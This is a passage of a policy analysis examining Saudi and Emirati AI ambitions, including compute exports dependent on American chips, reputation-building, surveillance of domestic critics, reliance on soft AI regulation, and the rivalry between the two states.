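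The seller explanation would be doubtful if the two countries kept most of their compute or gave much of it away. There is some evidence for the first possibility. Hexagon serves the Saudi government, and the UAE's plan to run half of its government on AI agents will use a lot of capacity at home. Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. But a 5-gigawatt campus is hard to justify by the needs of a country with around 11 million people.

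The part about open markets is less convincing. The UAE worked for and got privileged access to American chips, which is worth more while its neighbours lack it. It probably wants open markets for what it sells, but has less reason to object if the markets it buys from stay partly closed.

#### Can a state that depends on American chips be neutral?

Al Olama's comparison with Switzerland is weak on this point. Switzerland belonged to neither alliance in the Cold War, whereas the UAE gave up AI ties with one side to get chips from the other. In January 2026 it also joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said of American technology, "We are not hedging." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against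 Iran, as one reason for the better chip terms.

A country can take sides and still be a useful mediator. Qatar hosts a large American air base, and it hosted the talks between the United States and the Taliban that led to their 2020 agreement. The Taliban came because they wanted a channel to Washington, and Qatar's closeness to it was part of what Qatar had to offer. Similarly, China might well attend a meeting in Abu Dhabi on the safety of advanced AI.

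Supplying compute is different, because the host doesn't control who may use it. Suppose a university in Ghana rents chips from G42 to train a model of crop diseases, and then wants to bring in a laboratory in Shanghai. The Emiratis might want to agree, but would have to consider whether Washington would object. G42's monitoring system is meant to show American partners in real time that nobody is using the chips improperly, and according to the UAE Embassy it tracks "every 'token' and workload". The embassy doesn't explain how much of the Ghanaians' work the Americans could see.

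Soliman argued in a primer for the Middle East Institute (2026) that the Gulf states could pursue their AI ambitions with Beijing's help instead of Washington's, though the route would be longer and more complicated. Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* treats their work with both Chinese and Western companies as a way to keep some autonomy. The threat of turning to China may have helped them get better terms from Washington, but if they did turn to China, they would lose the chips that most of their projects need.

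Soliman's primer also describes their role more realistically. He expects Gulf data centres with American chips, cloud platforms and security rules to "anchor American standards" in the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. On this view the UAE is closer to a regional distributor than to a neutral broker. Customers may still benefit from lower prices, better Arabic or Swahili, and friendlier service than they would get from a company in California. But renting from Abu Dhabi won't free a government from dependence on Washington. If G42 becomes an American company by April, this will be even clearer when the Dialogue meets in New York four weeks later.

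### Standing and a reputation for responsibility

*Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the Gulf states want to become AI hubs that can "shape future norms" and project soft power. By this explanation, a good reputation in AI attracts investors and engineers, reassures the officials who approve chip exports, and gives foreign newspapers a subject other than oil and political prisoners. A government seeking that reputation would try to win seats on international bodies, rank highly and be the first to do things, and would like to launch its initiatives at the UN.

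The Gulf record includes many claims to international standing in AI. The ITU programme for the Saudi presentation in Geneva on 8 July calls the kingdom an "emerging global hub". SDAIA's president advertises Saudi Arabia's 14th place in a global AI index. Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, told the New Delhi panel that he was sad not every country had appointed an AI minister by 2026, nine years after his own appointment.

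All of this is easy to do, so it doesn't show whether a government is responsible or only wants to look responsible. A commitment that brought embarrassment or expense but little publicity would count against the reputation explanation. The obvious place to look for one is in how these governments treat their own critics, where they would least welcome outside scrutiny.

#### Speech and surveillance at home

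Human Rights Watch reported in August 2023 that a Saudi court had sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over his posts on X and his YouTube activity. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), confirmed the case to Fox News the following month. He said that he was ashamed of it, that bad laws were to blame and the government was changing them, and that he could not tell a judge to ignore the law. A court later replaced the death sentence with 30 years in prison.

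A UAE court sentenced the activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison in 2018 over his social media posts. Two years earlier, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found an attempt to put spyware on his phone and considered the UAE government the likely operator. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have called for his release. When newspapers reported in 2021 that the UAE was among the governments using the Pegasus spyware against journalists and activists, its foreign ministry called the allegations "categorically false". Saudi Arabia also denied using Pegasus.

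Neither case depended on AI, but AI makes this kind of policing much cheaper, because a model can read millions of posts that no police force has the staff to read. Dubai's police already use cameras with facial recognition, and Rasanah reports that regional rivalries have pushed Gulf governments towards AI-driven surveillance and intelligence analysis. Such systems can help catch thieves and spies, but where the law treats criticism of the government as a crime, they could also help police find critics.

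The ethics message has some substance. SDAIA's guidance may well lead a Saudi hospital to buy a fairer diagnostic tool. But there is no sign of a commitment to ethical limits on the police or the security services that is demanding enough to count against the reputation explanation.

G42's monitoring system shows that the UAE can accept very intrusive inspection when the reward is large enough. The inspectors are American and look for breaches of export rules. The system doesn't help a Dubai resident who thinks a camera has misidentified her, though similar technology could let an independent body check how ministries use AI.

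#### Testing the most advanced models

Guterres had asked for common ways to test the most advanced models, so a government that wanted a reputation for responsibility had an easy opportunity in Geneva. Al Olama didn't take it up, and the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's summary of Al-Swaha's speech doesn't mention testing either. Bahrain's minister came closest by proposing compatible approaches to safety.

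Saudi Arabia and the UAE have an unusual form of influence over the companies that build advanced models, although countries that mostly buy these models may see testing as a job for those that build them. A company that wants to train its next model in Abu Dhabi needs a site, power and a contract. The contract could require outside experts to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into hospital networks, before the company releases it.

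A government that imposed such a condition could lose the company's business to Texas. The condition would work better if Saudi Arabia and the UAE imposed it together, and better still if American data centres also had to meet it. A government mainly seeking reputation might accept the lost business to be first, so the ministers' silence is easier to understand if they were concerned about keeping customers.

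### Soft law that leaves governments and companies free

Tech Policy Press' *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* finds that Gulf regulation of AI rests mainly on non-binding instruments, and that the Saudi and Emirati strategies give economic concerns more weight than ethical and social ones. Under the fourth explanation, Gulf governments prefer this approach because principles and toolkits let them take part in discussions of ethics without changing how their police, ministries and AI companies operate. A government with that preference would also promote voluntary guidance abroad, as Saudi Arabia has done through the DCO.

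In New Delhi, Al Olama gave a more sympathetic reason for soft rules. He said no country gets regulation right the first time. When ChatGPT appeared, one European country banned it, while the UAE encouraged people to use it, expecting more good than harm. If harm appears, he said, the UAE prefers "gradual restriction rather than going from zero to 100". He also said that countries of the UAE's size "can't bully large companies" and do better by cooperating with them.

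This makes a good deal of sense, particularly for a small country that would lose a product if it set strange rules. It fits the UAE less well than Barbados. The UAE is a partner in one of the largest AI campuses in the world and is about to become a major customer for AI agents, so companies have strong reasons to accept its conditions.

Both countries also pass binding laws when they want to:

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
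|---|---|---|
| Binding | Personal data protection law; cybercrime and counter-terrorism laws that courts have used against online speech | Personal data protection law; cybercrime law that covers online speech; ban on social media for children under 15; rules on AI and personal data in Dubai's financial free zone |
| Mainly guidance | AI ethics principles; AI risk framework; ethics labels | National AI charter; AI ethics guidelines |

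Bahrain, Oman and Qatar also have data protection laws. But the UAE's federal data law does not apply to government bodies, and the Saudi law lets public bodies process data for security purposes without the usual consent. A shop in Abu Dhabi that uses AI on its customers' data therefore has duties under the UAE law that a federal ministry does not.

This pattern supports a narrower version of the explanation, in which the two governments tend to keep rules soft, or include exceptions, where the rules would restrain the state's own use of AI. They do use binding rules to control what residents say online and, increasingly, what companies do. One example is the UAE's ban on social media for younger children. In New Delhi, Al Olama had criticised governments that waited 15 years and then could only restrict, and his own country also ended up with a ban.

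Some of this has innocent explanations. Many governments exempt their security services from data laws, and many democracies still rely on voluntary AI guidance. Digital Watch's *Rapid AI growth tests regulation in the Gulf* describes regulators struggling to keep up with the technology, and an Atlantic Council report finds that the UAE's regulation is only beginning to become coherent and needs stronger ethical safeguards. It is hard to tell whether a government has not yet written a rule or does not want one. Al-Ghamdi's case suggests one difference from democracies, where critics can campaign for stronger rules without risking decades in prison, which makes it harder for a government to leave the gap open for long.

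Support for binding rules that limit a government's own conduct would count against this explanation. Bahrain's proposed study of an AI treaty is the best example, and it weakens the explanation considerably for Bahrain, although a treaty could still exempt security services. Al Olama's call for an independent judiciary would also count against the explanation if the UAE developed it into a proposal, but so far the UAE has not. Its federal plan for AI agents leaves ministries largely to evaluate themselves.

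Both governments could require their ministries by law to publish the error rates of any AI system that decides on benefits, visas or arrests, and to let people appeal to a human official. This would not deter Nvidia or any foreign customer, so commercial reasons could not explain a refusal.

### A common Gulf policy or two rivals

The explanations above treat Saudi Arabia and the UAE as following similar policies, and they do, mainly because they want the same things. *AI Oases*, a paper on the two countries' AI industries, describes a "silent" rivalry between them for regional leadership. The ECFR analysis says the UAE is "aggressively competing" with Saudi Arabia. BISI's *Private algorithms and public force* adds that each country's ties to the United States and China increasingly shape the contest.

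In theory, the Gulf states have strong reasons to adopt a common policy. Soliman, writing for the Middle East Institute, proposes that they build their own compute quickly and connect it across the region afterwards, which could create a third large centre of computing power after the United States and China. The war has made the idea more attractive, because a customer's work could move to Riyadh or Muscat if a missile hit a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Six governments bargaining together might also get better terms from Washington than each gets alone.

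The Atlantic Council notes "limited formal coordination" among the Gulf states on AI so far. It describes the UAE as specialising in infrastructure, Saudi Arabia in industrial productivity and Qatar in diplomacy. This division of labour would be a reasonable basis for a common policy, but the three have not agreed on it. Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia wants to sell compute, and Qatar's new ethics alliance overlaps with ICAIRE. The Gulf Cooperation Council does have an AI ethics framework, but agreeing on a shared document is much easier than agreeing how to divide customers.

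American policy makes cooperation harder. The July rule lets approved companies receive chips at sites in the UAE, but moving those chips to Saudi Arabia would need separate permission. The UAE has little reason to press for Saudi Arabia to get the same status, because an American company choosing between the two countries now faces less paperwork in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia could respond with cheaper power or more generous financing. Humain already plans a $10 billion venture fund that will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom.

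For poorer countries, this rivalry may be more useful than a common Gulf policy. A Kenyan ministry that can negotiate with both Saudi Arabia and the UAE might get a lower price, a data centre in Kenya or a guarantee that nobody can cut it off without notice. A single Gulf supplier would have less reason to agree to such terms. But competition over price will not help with safety, because each government has a reason to attract customers by asking them fewer questions about what they plan to train.
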